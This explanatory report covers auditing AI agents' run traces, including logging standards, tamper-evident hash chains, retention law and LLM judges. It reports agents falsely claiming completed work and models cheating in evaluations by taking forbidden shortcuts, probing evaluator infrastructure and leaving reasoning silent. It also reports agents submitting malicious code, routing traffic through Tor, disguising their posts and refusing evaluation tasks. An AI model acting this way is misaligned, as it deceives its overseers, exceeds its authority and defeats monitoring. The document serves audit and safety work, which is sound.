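# Auditing and Learning from the Full Records of AI Agents' Runs

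## What the full record of an agent's run is, and what it is used for afterwards

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a database query or a payment function, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Agents now write software, serve customers and operate websites. The software around the model can record each step, and people later use this record to establish what the agent did, measure how well it performs, or improve it.

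The records are long. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, collected 6,390 of them from nine models working on 71 cybersecurity tasks. Most had between 100 and 800 messages, and many contained more than 10,000 words.

### Agent, scaffold, run and trace

A language model on its own only produces text. The *scaffold*, which some authors call a harness, is the software that turns the model into an agent. It supplies the prompts and tools, carries out the tool calls, and feeds the results back to the model in a loop. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) use "harness" for all the code that runs between model calls. They cite measurements in which coding scaffolds around the same model differed by up to a factor of 40 in how much text they consumed per solved task. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model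 and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. Model outputs vary, so evaluators often do several runs with the same agent on the same task.

The ordered record of a run is its *trace*. Other names in the literature are trajectory, transcript and log. In the scaffold that the UK AI Security Institute used, a trace opens with a system message about the agent's role and a user message with the task. The model then produces an output with up to three parts: hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call. The tool's result comes next, then another model output, and so on until the attempt ends. In symbols:

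trace = (*c*, *y*₁, *r*₁, *y*₂, *r*₂, …, *y*ₙ, *g*)

Here *c* is the instructions, including the rules and tool descriptions; *y*ₜ is the model's output at step *t*, including the arguments of any tool call; *r*ₜ is the tool result or customer's reply that came back; and *g* is the final grading, if there was one. A trace with all of these is a *complete trace*. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, would also keep the material the grader saw and its *rubric*, the written procedure it used to decide, because graders make mistakes too.

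A trace records only part of a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write a run as *x*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *x*₁, … , *a*₍T−1₎, *o*_T, *x*_T, where *a* is an action, *o* its observed result and *x* the state of the agent and its surroundings. Nobody observes the states in full. A trace contains actions and observed results, often with gaps such as missing approvals, and the reader has to infer the rest.

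### An invented run at an airline

The example below is invented, but its rules resemble those in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Its rules let an agent cancel an economy booking only if the customer bought it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the case. The agent has to check these conditions itself because the cancellation tool does not.

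In the invented case, a customer holds two bookings for the same day. Booking A is a refundable business fare. Booking B is a basic economy fare bought weeks ago without insurance, so under the rules the customer can't cancel it or get a refund.

| Step | Entry in the trace | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's message | The customer asks the agent to cancel the refundable booking and keep the other |
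| 2 | Tool call and result | The agent looks up the account |
| 3 | Tool call and result | The agent retrieves both bookings; the result lists A as refundable and B as non-refundable |
| 4 | Model output | The agent misreads the fare class and takes B for the refundable booking |
| 5 | Message and reply | The agent proposes to cancel B, "your refundable booking", and the customer agrees |
| 6 | Tool call and result | The agent cancels B |
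| 7 | Tool call and result | The agent pays a refund of $480, against the airline's rules |
| 8 | Final message | The agent reports that it has cancelled the refundable booking and refunded $480 |

The causal error is at step 4, where the agent misread the fare class. This changed nothing outside the model's context, but if the agent had read it correctly, the rest of the run would have gone right. The harm came at steps 6 and 7, when the customer lost a seat they wanted to keep and the airline paid out money it did not owe. Blocking the tool at step 6 would have prevented that harm but not corrected the misreading. The report at step 8 is misleading, so nobody looks for the other two problems.

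Wang and colleagues take their terms for this from the older field of dependable computing. A *fault* is a candidate cause, an *error* is a deviation in state, and a *failure* is a violation of what the service should do. In the airline run, the fault is the misreading, the error is the false fare class that then stays in the agent's context, and the failure begins with the cancellation. *Failure attribution* is the search for the step that caused a run to fail and, if there are several agents, for the one responsible.

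A person who saw only the final message would miss all of this, because the message describes a finished task and the customer did consent, though on false information. The evidence is in step 3, where the database returned the correct fare class. This is apparently common. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the traces, with one instance per trace, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

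### Why the final message is not enough

Agents often give misleading final reports, even on feasible tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review jobs small enough to fit into the model's context, then compared each report with the files the agent had opened. Their test was lenient because one line unique to a file was enough to count that file as covered. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they claimed full coverage or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

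The same problem occurs in customer service. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, and found 616 in which the agent claimed to have completed an action that had not taken place. Such false claims made up 45% of all failures in the airline part. Advani classified the closing messages by text patterns, and the classifications agreed with human labels in 91.5% of 200 checked cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) gives a blunter example, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota on a mailbox clean-up, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

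The invented airline run is harder to catch than these because the cancellation and the refund did take place. The method in *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) can catch it. It divides an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, then compares them with each other and with the rules. In this run, the agent's claims match its tool calls. But what it told the customer does not match the data it retrieved, since it called B refundable at step 5, and its writes broke the rules at steps 6 and 7. An auditor who only compared claims with tool calls would pass this run.

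### Outcome scores and review of the process

An *outcome score* is a grade for the end result alone, such as pass or fail. It is better evidence than the final message because the grader can check the database instead of relying on what the agent says. A grader that compared the airline's final database with the correct one would fail the invented run, but would not show that step 4 was the cause. A laxer grader that checked only for one cancelled booking and one refund would pass it.

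In Wang and colleagues' formal definitions, a task has a goal *G* and a set of authorised actions. The agent completes the task if *G* holds in the final state *x*_T. For *rule-compliant* completion, every action *a*ₜ must also belong to the authorised set, and any condition that has to hold throughout the run must do so. (A *rule* here is a statement of what an agent may do. Many papers call this a "policy", but in reinforcement learning that word means the model's own behaviour.) Because compliance depends on every step, an outcome score based only on the final state cannot establish it.

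*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a benchmark run in which an airline customer with seven reservations asked an agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and received the full score of 1.0. The paper's tool, AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses language models to check the trace against them, gave the run 85 out of 100. The agent had repeatedly combined a tool call with a message to the customer, which the rules forbid, and had not looked at the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. Both faults are mild, and the second check came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted for the task.

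Cao and colleagues found more on τ-bench, where between 27% and 78% of reported successes contained some hidden violation. They counted unanswered customer questions as well as broken rules. To find these, they used GPT-5 as an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads a trace and returns a verdict or score, and such judges make errors.

### Audit, evaluation and learning

**Audit.** The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and judging it against criteria. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the audit of an agent to establishing what happened, whether it complied with the rules, and who or what was responsible. The paper allows three answers on compliance: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. If the airline's trace lacked the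 result of step 3, an auditor would see a cancellation and a payment but could not tell whether either was wrong.

An auditor needs enough evidence to connect a claim with its basis. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) stress in *LEDGER* that a reviewer with access to every event still has to reconstruct which actions and checks bear on a given conclusion. In one released trace that Wang and colleagues discuss, an agent in a simulated company needed to ask a colleague a question. It renamed an account to that colleague's name, wrote to someone else, and waited for 81 turns. Only two of the log's 201 events, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and an auditor has to find them.

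A *post-hoc audit* takes place after the run has ended, while a *run-time check* happens as the agent works and can stop or delay an action. At step 6, a run-time check could have compared the fare class with the rules and blocked the cancellation. A post-hoc auditor starts after the $480 is gone, but can examine the whole run, including the final report and any later complaint.

**Evaluation.** Evaluators read traces to check whether a score fairly measures what an agent can do. The UK AI Security Institute noticed that about 30% of one model's traces were unusually long, at around 800 messages, and that 95% of the model's messages in those traces were refusals. Evaluators looking only at the pass rate would have taken these attempts as evidence of inability, though the model had not tried the tasks.

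Kirgis and colleagues used agents' traces to find errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. Without them, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The traces also showed a weakness in GPT-4 Turbo that its score did not reflect. It scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but simulated customers who pressed for an exception talked it into an improper credit, refund or upgrade about four times as often.

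To improve an agent from its traces, a developer needs to know which steps were good and which were bad. In the airline run, the agent should repeat steps 2 and 3 but not step 4. A single "fail" for the run penalizes every step, while a mistaken "pass" rewards every step, including the misreading. If the figures from Cao and colleagues are roughly right, training an agent to imitate every run with a passing score would also train it to break rules.

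*Offline learning* means improving an agent from stored traces, without new interaction during learning. In learning by fresh trial, the agent acts again, sees the consequences and adjusts. Learning from stored runs costs less, and no customer loses a seat while the agent learns. But stored runs don't record the response to an action the agent never took. For example, the airline's trace doesn't show how the customer would have answered at step 5 if the agent had named the fare class correctly.

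### How often a flag is right

With thousands of traces, reviewers depend on a *scanner*, a program that goes through many traces in search of one behaviour, by text search or with an LLM judge. Four quantities describe how it performs:

- *prevalence*, *p*: the share of runs in which the behaviour truly occurs
- *sensitivity*, *s*: the share of true cases that the scanner flags
- *false-positive rate*, *f*: the share of harmless runs that the scanner flags
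- *precision*: the share of flags that are true

In a store of *N* runs the scanner flags *psN* true cases and (1 − *p*)*fN* harmless ones. Hence:

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table is for a hypothetical scanner with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05 that searches 10,000 runs for false claims of success. The middle row uses the prevalence in Advani's collection, 616 in 9,876, with all other runs counted as harmless.

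| Prevalence | True cases | True cases flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% |
| 6.2% (Advani's collection) | 624 | 561 | 469 | 54.5% |
| 0.1% (a rare behaviour) | 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

The scanner is the same in every row and only the prevalence changes, so a precision measured on a balanced test set does not carry over to a store of real runs. For half the flags on the rare behaviour to be true, *f* would have to fall to about 0.0009, meaning that the scanner flagged fewer than one harmless run in a thousand.

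How much this matters depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues argue that in a search for rare and serious incidents, such as a deleted database, the evaluator should worry most about misses, since people can check the flagged runs by hand. Reading 509 traces to find nine incidents may be worth it. The same scanner would be useless for estimating how common the behaviour is, because it flags 5.1% of runs when only 0.1% contain it. To estimate *s*, reviewers have to read a sample of the runs that the scanner did not flag as well as the flagged ones.

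## Recording a run: what must be captured and what the record can miss

Any later use of a trace depends on what software stored during the run, and no single program has access to everything that happens in a run.

### The parts of a complete trace

Kirgis and colleagues divide a trace into inputs, execution and outputs, and assign each part to the component that produces it. In an evaluation, these components are the benchmark, the scaffold and the model. In everyday use, the company and its customers supply the task instead of a benchmark.

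| Part | Contents | Who or what produces it | In the airline run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task, rules and constraints | Benchmark, or the company and customer | The customer's request and the cancellation rules |
| Inputs | Tools, prompts, stop conditions | Scaffold | Descriptions of the lookup, cancellation and refund tools |
| Inputs | Model-level system prompt | Model provider | Text the airline may never see |
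| Execution | Reasoning, messages, tool calls with arguments | Model | The misreading at step 4, the proposal at step 5, the calls at steps 6 and 7 |
| Execution | Tool results, error messages, changed state | Tools, through the scaffold | The two fare classes at step 3 |
| Outputs | Final submission | Model | The report at step 8 |
| Outputs | Grader's input, rubric and decision | Grader | The final database, the rule for comparing it, and the verdict |

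A run's inputs can be hard to reassemble because they come from different parties. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which the benchmark's instructions on when to decline to answer conflicted with the scaffold's prompts, which lowered the agents' accuracy. A reviewer who had only the benchmark's instructions would attribute the errors to the model.

The execution part should record the order of tool calls and their arguments. An entry that records only a call to the cancellation tool doesn't show which booking the agent cancelled. Some runs take thousands of steps or split into sub-agents that work in parallel, so each entry should also identify the agent that made it and the entry it followed. The trace should also include why the run stopped, since an agent that ran out of time is different from one that gave up.

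The grader's part of the record can expose scoring errors that nobody could find from the score alone. Among the cases Kirgis and colleagues collected, a scoring bug in HCAST, a task suite from the evaluation organisation METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overly strict confidence intervals in another benchmark, CORE-Bench, caused a 17% underestimate for a different model.

How much of the record an auditor needs depends on the purpose. The execution part may be enough to look for signs of skill in a failed run. To decide whether an agent got its score by a forbidden shortcut, the auditor also needs the full instructions, because they define what was forbidden.

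### Where the recording happens

Most traces come from the scaffold, since every prompt, model output and tool result passes through it. But if a tool starts a program that opens a network connection, the scaffold may record only the command and the text it returned. The operating system can log the program and the files it changed, and network equipment can log the connection. The tools also have their own records. In the airline run, the booking database and the payment system would each have an entry for what the agent did at steps 6 and 7.

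The model provider keeps its own record of requests and responses, sometimes including reasoning that it doesn't pass on to customers. Many companies also send their model calls through a gateway, a server between their applications and the providers. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) lists what a gateway can record, including the model requested, the model that answered, the delay and the amount of text. A gateway cannot record planning or tools that run inside the application, or calls that bypass the gateway.

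Comparing independent records exposes the gaps in each. The airline's payment system should show one $480 refund, matching the one refund call in the trace. A refund with no matching call suggests that the trace is incomplete. If the trace contains the call but the payment system shows no refund, that suggests the agent's report of a refund is false.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a serious incident that the institute discovered in July 2026. Staff had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models with open internet access. On July 28, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff then read the agent's trace and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. After scanning the other traces and checking them by hand, they counted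 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The activity had begun on July 25.

The traces contained the evidence, but nobody was watching them during the runs. The alarm came from the network log, which lacked the information to explain it. AISI also found that one agent had left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that agents in other runs discovered and used them. An auditor who read each run separately could see those accounts in use without knowing where they came from.

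### OpenTelemetry and Inspect

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that software emits about how it runs. Its basic unit is the *span*, a timed record, with named attributes, of one operation such as a model call. Its conventions for generative AI set those names so that software from different vendors can read the same data.

These conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a short notice on the old page, directs readers to a separate repository. Wang dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on August 21 the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release. Field names can therefore change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* said existing software should keep emitting its older version by default. Anyone who stores traces should store the version number with them.

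The bigger problem for an auditor is that the conventions leave out content by default. The version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* published before the move recommended recording a tool's name but made its arguments and results opt-in. It also recommended that software not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs unless the operator turns this on, and Wang confirms that content capture is still opt-in. With default settings, the airline's record would be a list of model and tool calls with times and text volumes. It would not contain the fare class from step 3, the false statement at step 5 or the booking that the agent cancelled at step 6, so an auditor could only conclude that the record was insufficient.

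OpenTelemetry's reasons for this default are that content is often large, storage costs money, privacy rules may apply, and the engineers who monitor response times should not necessarily read customers' messages. For production systems with sensitive data or high volume, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the span. This also works for audits, as long as both stores keep their data for the same length of time. The conventions also allow sampling, in which a system keeps only some of its spans. A sample is enough to measure delays, but it is useless to an auditor if it omits the run that a customer complains about.

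Inspect, AISI's framework for running evaluations, records much more by default. According to AISI's *Log Files*, it writes a log for every task, including failed and interrupted ones. The log contains the configuration, the usage statistics, any errors, and each sample's input, messages, events, output, target and score. By default, logs are saved as *.eval* files, a compressed binary format that typically takes an eighth of the space of plain-text *.json*.

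Size is a real constraint because a scaffold typically sends the whole history to the model again at every call. If each step adds one output and one result, call *k* resends 2(*k* − 1) earlier messages, so *n* calls resend

2(0 + 1 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *n*(*n* − 1)

messages in total. For 400 calls that makes 159,600 copies of about 800 distinct messages. Recent versions of Inspect store repeated messages once, and AISI reports that this and better compression shrink typical agent logs about tenfold.

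Inspect's logs also have gaps. By default, Inspect stores the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. For other calls, it stores only its own representation, which is usually enough, but a reader could not see a bug in the conversion. Evaluators can set an option to store every raw call. Inspect also keeps the provider's identifiers for most requests, so an evaluator can ask the provider about a particular request.

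Reviewers can correct a score in an Inspect log. If they use the supplied functions, the file keeps the original value, the new one, the editor's name and the reason. This does not protect against tampering, because anyone with write access can change any field, including the edit history.

### Tamper evidence with a hash chain

A *hash function* H turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, the hash. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, any change to the data produces a different hash for all practical purposes. A *hash chain* applies this to a log by including the previous hash in each new one:

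*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is record number *i* in the log, whether a model output or a tool result, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value.

As an example, take the last three steps of the airline run and a toy function that can be checked by hand. Let H(*h*, *r*) be the remainder when 31*h* + *r* is divided by 997, and let *h*₀ = 1. The records are 2 (the agent cancels booking B, the second booking), 480 (the refund in dollars) and 1 (the agent reports success).

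| Record | Original hash | Hash with the refund altered to $48 |
|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ = 2 | 31 × 1 + 2 = 33, remainder **33** | **33** |
| *r*₂ = 480 | 31 × 33 + 480 = 1,503, remainder **506** | 31 × 33 + 48 = 1,071, remainder **74** |
| *r*₃ = 1 | 31 × 506 + 1 = 15,687, remainder **732** | 31 × 74 + 1 = 2,295, remainder **301** |

Suppose an employee later changes the refund from 480 to 48. If they leave the stored hashes alone, a verifier recomputes 74 for the second record, finds 506 in the file and reports a break there. If the employee also replaces 506 with 74, the break moves to the third record, where the verifier computes 301 but finds 732. If the employee recomputes the whole chain, the file contains 33, 74 and 301 and passes verification. Only someone who kept a copy of 732 elsewhere can then detect the change, by comparing it with the 301 in the file.

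Deleting the end of the log is even easier, because the first two records, with 33 and 506, form a valid chain on their own. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, reports both weaknesses in its own log. The same administrator controls the log and the verifier, and could shorten the log or rewrite it from any point. The remedy is to regularly store the latest hash and the number of entries with a second party. The software can connect to such a store, but its makers do not run one.

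Working implementations follow the same formula. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype whose verifier replays the chain and returns the number of events checked and the position of the first mismatch. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, each row also has a sequence number, so the verifier can tell a missing row from an altered one. The idea is much older than AI agents, and *VCT* (2026) traces it to a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey that changes the secret key as the log grows, so that an intruder who takes over the logging machine can't alter earlier entries without detection. *VCT* also notes that a single chain is a poor fit for branching conversations, and instead links each exchange to its parent. An agent with several sub-agents would need something similar.

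A chain whose latest hash is kept safe proves that nobody has edited the records since they entered it, but not that they were true or complete when they entered. If faulty software had originally written 48 for the refund, then 33, 74 and 301 would be the genuine hashes. The agent's misleading report at step 8 also passes verification, because the agent did write it. And if a tool call never reaches the recorder, the chain has no gap, because the recorder numbers only what it receives.

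The recorder has to be outside the agent's reach, because an agent that can run commands on the machine that writes the log could stop the recording, add false entries or rebuild the chain. Agents sometimes target the systems around them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that was given an accidentally unsolvable task and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. AISI writes that it could have succeeded against a less secure design. In AISI's July incident, an agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after its malicious proposal was publicly challenged. Investigators of that month's attack on Hugging Face had to work with altered and missing records. *aiAuthZ* keeps its keys, rules and log on a different machine from the agent, and its service logs every decision about a tool call.

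### Written reasoning and self-reports as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Kirgis and colleagues consider it especially important to record because it often shows a model's intentions before its actions do. However, AISI's July 2026 analysis shows how often the chain of thought does not reveal those intentions in advance.

The models had to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system while following a stated scope and rules. AISI defined cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action taken as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not the model meant to deceive. An LLM judge read each trace and labelled both the run and each action in it. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating people had found by hand. The judge still misses some cases, so the results are lower bounds on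 cheating.

All five models cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). When AISI later asked the models about suspicious or forbidden actions, they did not consistently acknowledge them and described the conduct as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was permitted, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

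The written reasoning was also incomplete. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning at all in 87% of its cheating cases, because it adjusts how much it reasons for each action and can skip reasoning entirely. GPT-5.6 Sol did write reasoning, but in 40% of its cheating cases that reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it lacked full access to their reasoning. A trace should record which of these situations applies, because an empty reasoning field can otherwise be mistaken for reasoning that showed no misconduct.

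These figures allow a rough estimate of what silence in the reasoning is worth. Let *q* be the share of runs with cheating and *m* the share of cheating runs whose reasoning contains no sign of it. If honest runs never contain such a sign, the chance that a silent run involved cheating is

*qm* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*)

For GPT-5.6 Sol, with *q* = 12.6% and *m* = 40%, this comes to 5.5%, so clean reasoning cuts the probability by a little more than half. For Opus 4.7, with *q* = 9.1% and *m* = 87%, the probability falls only to 8.0%. These results are approximate because the calculation treats each of AISI's cheating cases as one run.

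An explicit mention of a forbidden plan is much stronger evidence, though it still needs checking against the tool calls. AISI saw some models consider whether an action would be cheating and then refrain, while others considered it and went ahead. In the airline run, reasoning at step 4 that called B a business fare would be evidence that the agent misread the data. Without that reasoning, the auditor has only the false statement at step 5 and can't tell whether it was a misreading or a deliberate falsehood.

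### Why a replay may not reproduce the run

Running an agent again may not fill a gap in its trace, because the agent may behave differently the second time. Inspect can export the configuration from a log so that an evaluator can repeat the evaluation, but this reproduces only the set-up. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and setting a *seed*, a number used to fix the random choices, does not guarantee the same output. OpenTelemetry's definition of the seed field says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to give the same result. The provider may also have changed the model behind the name, which is why OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate fields for the model that the application requested and the one that produced the response.

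The agent's environment changes too. After the airline run, booking B is no longer active, so repeating step 3 would return different data. An investigator would have to restore the database as it was or feed the agent the stored tool results. Stored results only work while the agent makes the same calls as before, because the trace contains no result for a new call.

A successful replay is therefore weak evidence that the original run succeeded. If the agent misreads the fare class in 5% of attempts, the chance that it reads it correctly in all of 20 independent replays is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Replays are more useful for estimating how often an error happens than for establishing what happened in a particular run.

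### Retention, privacy and the law

A complete trace of the airline run contains the customer's name, travel plans and payment. The more useful the trace is to an auditor, the more harm a leak would do, and data protection law may require the airline to delete the trace. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

Deleting content would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing each row's hash from the decision on the tool call and a digest of the content, itself a hash. It stores the encrypted content alongside but leaves it out of the row's hash. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content, marks the row and adds the erasure to the chain as a new event. Anyone can still verify that the agent asked for a refund and that the system allowed it, but nobody can read what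 the agent had seen beforehand, so the evidence for the misreading is gone. An outsider can also work out short, predictable content, such as a fare class, by hashing every possible value and comparing the results with the digest, unless the system mixes in a secret value.

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires logging for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the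 systems. As *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes, Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence or list the parts of an agent's trace.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published that month in the National Law Review, it moves the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The airline's agent would probably be exempt even then, since cancelling bookings is not on the list.

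Six months can be too short a retention period. A customer whose flight is eight months away may first learn at the airport that the agent cancelled the wrong booking. The payment system will probably still show the $480, but an airline that keeps traces for six months will have deleted the fare class and the misleading question at step 5. Evaluators face the same limit. After its July incident, AISI began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, which is possible only where the traces still exist. The phrase "under their control" also leaves a gap, because a deployer may keep its own scaffold's log while the model provider deletes the raw requests and hidden reasoning on its own schedule. An organisation that learns of a complaint or incident should therefore suspend deletion at once and ask its providers to do the same. For bookings, it would make more sense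 to count the retention period from the date of travel than from the date of the run.

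## Using a language model to judge a whole run

Evaluators often give a trace to an LLM judge because reading it takes a person a long time. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people labeled every step of runs in which agents operated a computer, and each task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours.

The method comes from chatbot evaluation. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chat answers more than 80% of the time. A run is harder to judge than a chat answer because the decisive evidence may be one line among hundreds of steps, as the fare class was in the airline run.

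### What the judge receives and returns

The judge always needs the task and some form of the trace. To check whether the agent followed the rules, it also needs the rules themselves, such as the airline's conditions for a refund. Some judges also get a reference answer. For the airline run, this could be the correct final state, with booking A cancelled and refunded and booking B still active. A judge with this reference could mark the run as failed without detecting the misreading at step 4. The drawback is that someone has to prepare a reference for every task.

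*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) prints the full prompt of a simple judge for agents that operate Android phones. The prompt contains the task, followed by the agent's action and a screenshot for each step. The judge must decide whether the agent achieved the main goal, regardless of the path it took. A run still counts as a success if the agent made a mistake and corrected it, or if it succeeded partway through and did not later undo the result. The judge returns a 1 or a 0, a confidence of high, medium or low, and a reason of one or two sentences. These instructions suit a measurement of ability but would be wrong for an audit, where the path matters.

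Long traces may not fit into the judge's context, so evaluators cut or summarise them. The simple judge takes at most 48 screenshots, spread evenly over the run and always including the first and last. Only 12 of the 931 traces in the study had more than 48. When Wang, Gu and colleagues lowered the limit to eight, most traces lost screenshots, but accuracy with GPT-5-mini was still 89.6%. Choosing the screenshots around informative actions, such as typing or switching apps, gave 89.3%. Phone tasks are short, though, and cutting a run of several hundred steps is more likely to remove the line that matters. In the airline run, an excerpt of steps 6 to 8 would show a cancellation, a refund and a report of success, and no judge could tell from it that anything was wrong.

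Wang, Zhang and colleagues moved in the opposite direction, from many small requests to one large one. Their tasks consist of subgoals, and they first asked the judge about each pair of step and subgoal separately, which comes to 900 pairs for a run of 100 steps and nine subgoals. They then asked once per step and included the judge's earlier answers. This reduced the number of requests, but the steps had to be judged in order. In the final design, one request contains the whole trace, which can include hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of that size, so the choice of judge depended partly on what the provider's servers could handle.

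### One verdict, a rubric or a label for every step

A single pass or fail is easy to compare with a human label, but it does not show what went wrong. A rubric splits the judgment into several questions. The judge from *AgentRewardBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Lù and colleagues, answers four: whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects, acted efficiently, and got stuck in a loop. On the airline run, a correct judge would report a failure with serious side effects, which is more useful to the airline than "fail" alone.

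A3, a benchmark for phone agents, uses another kind of rubric. A language model first splits the task into necessary sub-goals, and the judge then checks the screenshots for each one. If a run passes only when every item passes, small errors add up. A judge that recognises each achieved item 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of successful runs with five items.

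Step-by-step scoring labels every action. OSWorld-Pro has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on the ones before it. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer labelled the same steps before seeing the annotator's answers, which gives a human standard to compare the judge against.

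The table compares that reviewer with the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The first four rows use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" answers. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Each label is scored only where the judge got the preceding label right.

| What the judge decides | Second human | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step targets | 98.4 | 97.0 |
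| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Final status of each subgoal (% correct) | 95.6 | 94.1 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising that something is finished, but much worse at deciding whether a step helped or whether the agent was attempting the impossible. Human annotators marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while Sol did so in only 5.1%. Sol came closer without any reasoning, at 9.7%. On the airline run, such a judge would probably detect that the agent never cancelled the refundable booking, but would be less reliable at identifying which earlier step set the run back.

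The judge's 94.1% agreement is per subgoal, but OSWorld-Pro's main score for an agent is the share of tasks in which it completed every feasible subgoal. The average task has 9.2 subgoals, so if errors were independent, the judge would get every subgoal right in 0.941⁹·² = 57% of tasks, and the human reviewer in 66%. Errors probably cluster because the subgoals depend on each other, so the true figures should be higher.

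Judges may also favour models from their own family. Wang, Zhang and colleagues find it reassuring that Sol ranked four Claude models above itself, but this is weak evidence against such a bias because nobody knows what score human annotators would have given Sol.

### How often judges agree with people

Lù and colleagues' AgentRewardBench tested 12 judges against expert labels on 1,302 traces of web agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues' MobileJudgeBench did the same for phone agents with more judges, and also examined how judge errors affect published results. It contains 931 traces from four agents working on 289 tasks in 68 apps. Two to four graduate students watched each run and marked it as a success or failure. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The final labels were 492 successes and 439 failures.

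The team ran six judge methods on each of five models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6V and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. All five date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

| Judge method | What the judge reads | Accuracy across five models |
|---|---|---|
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and a list of its elements | 76.4–83.8% |
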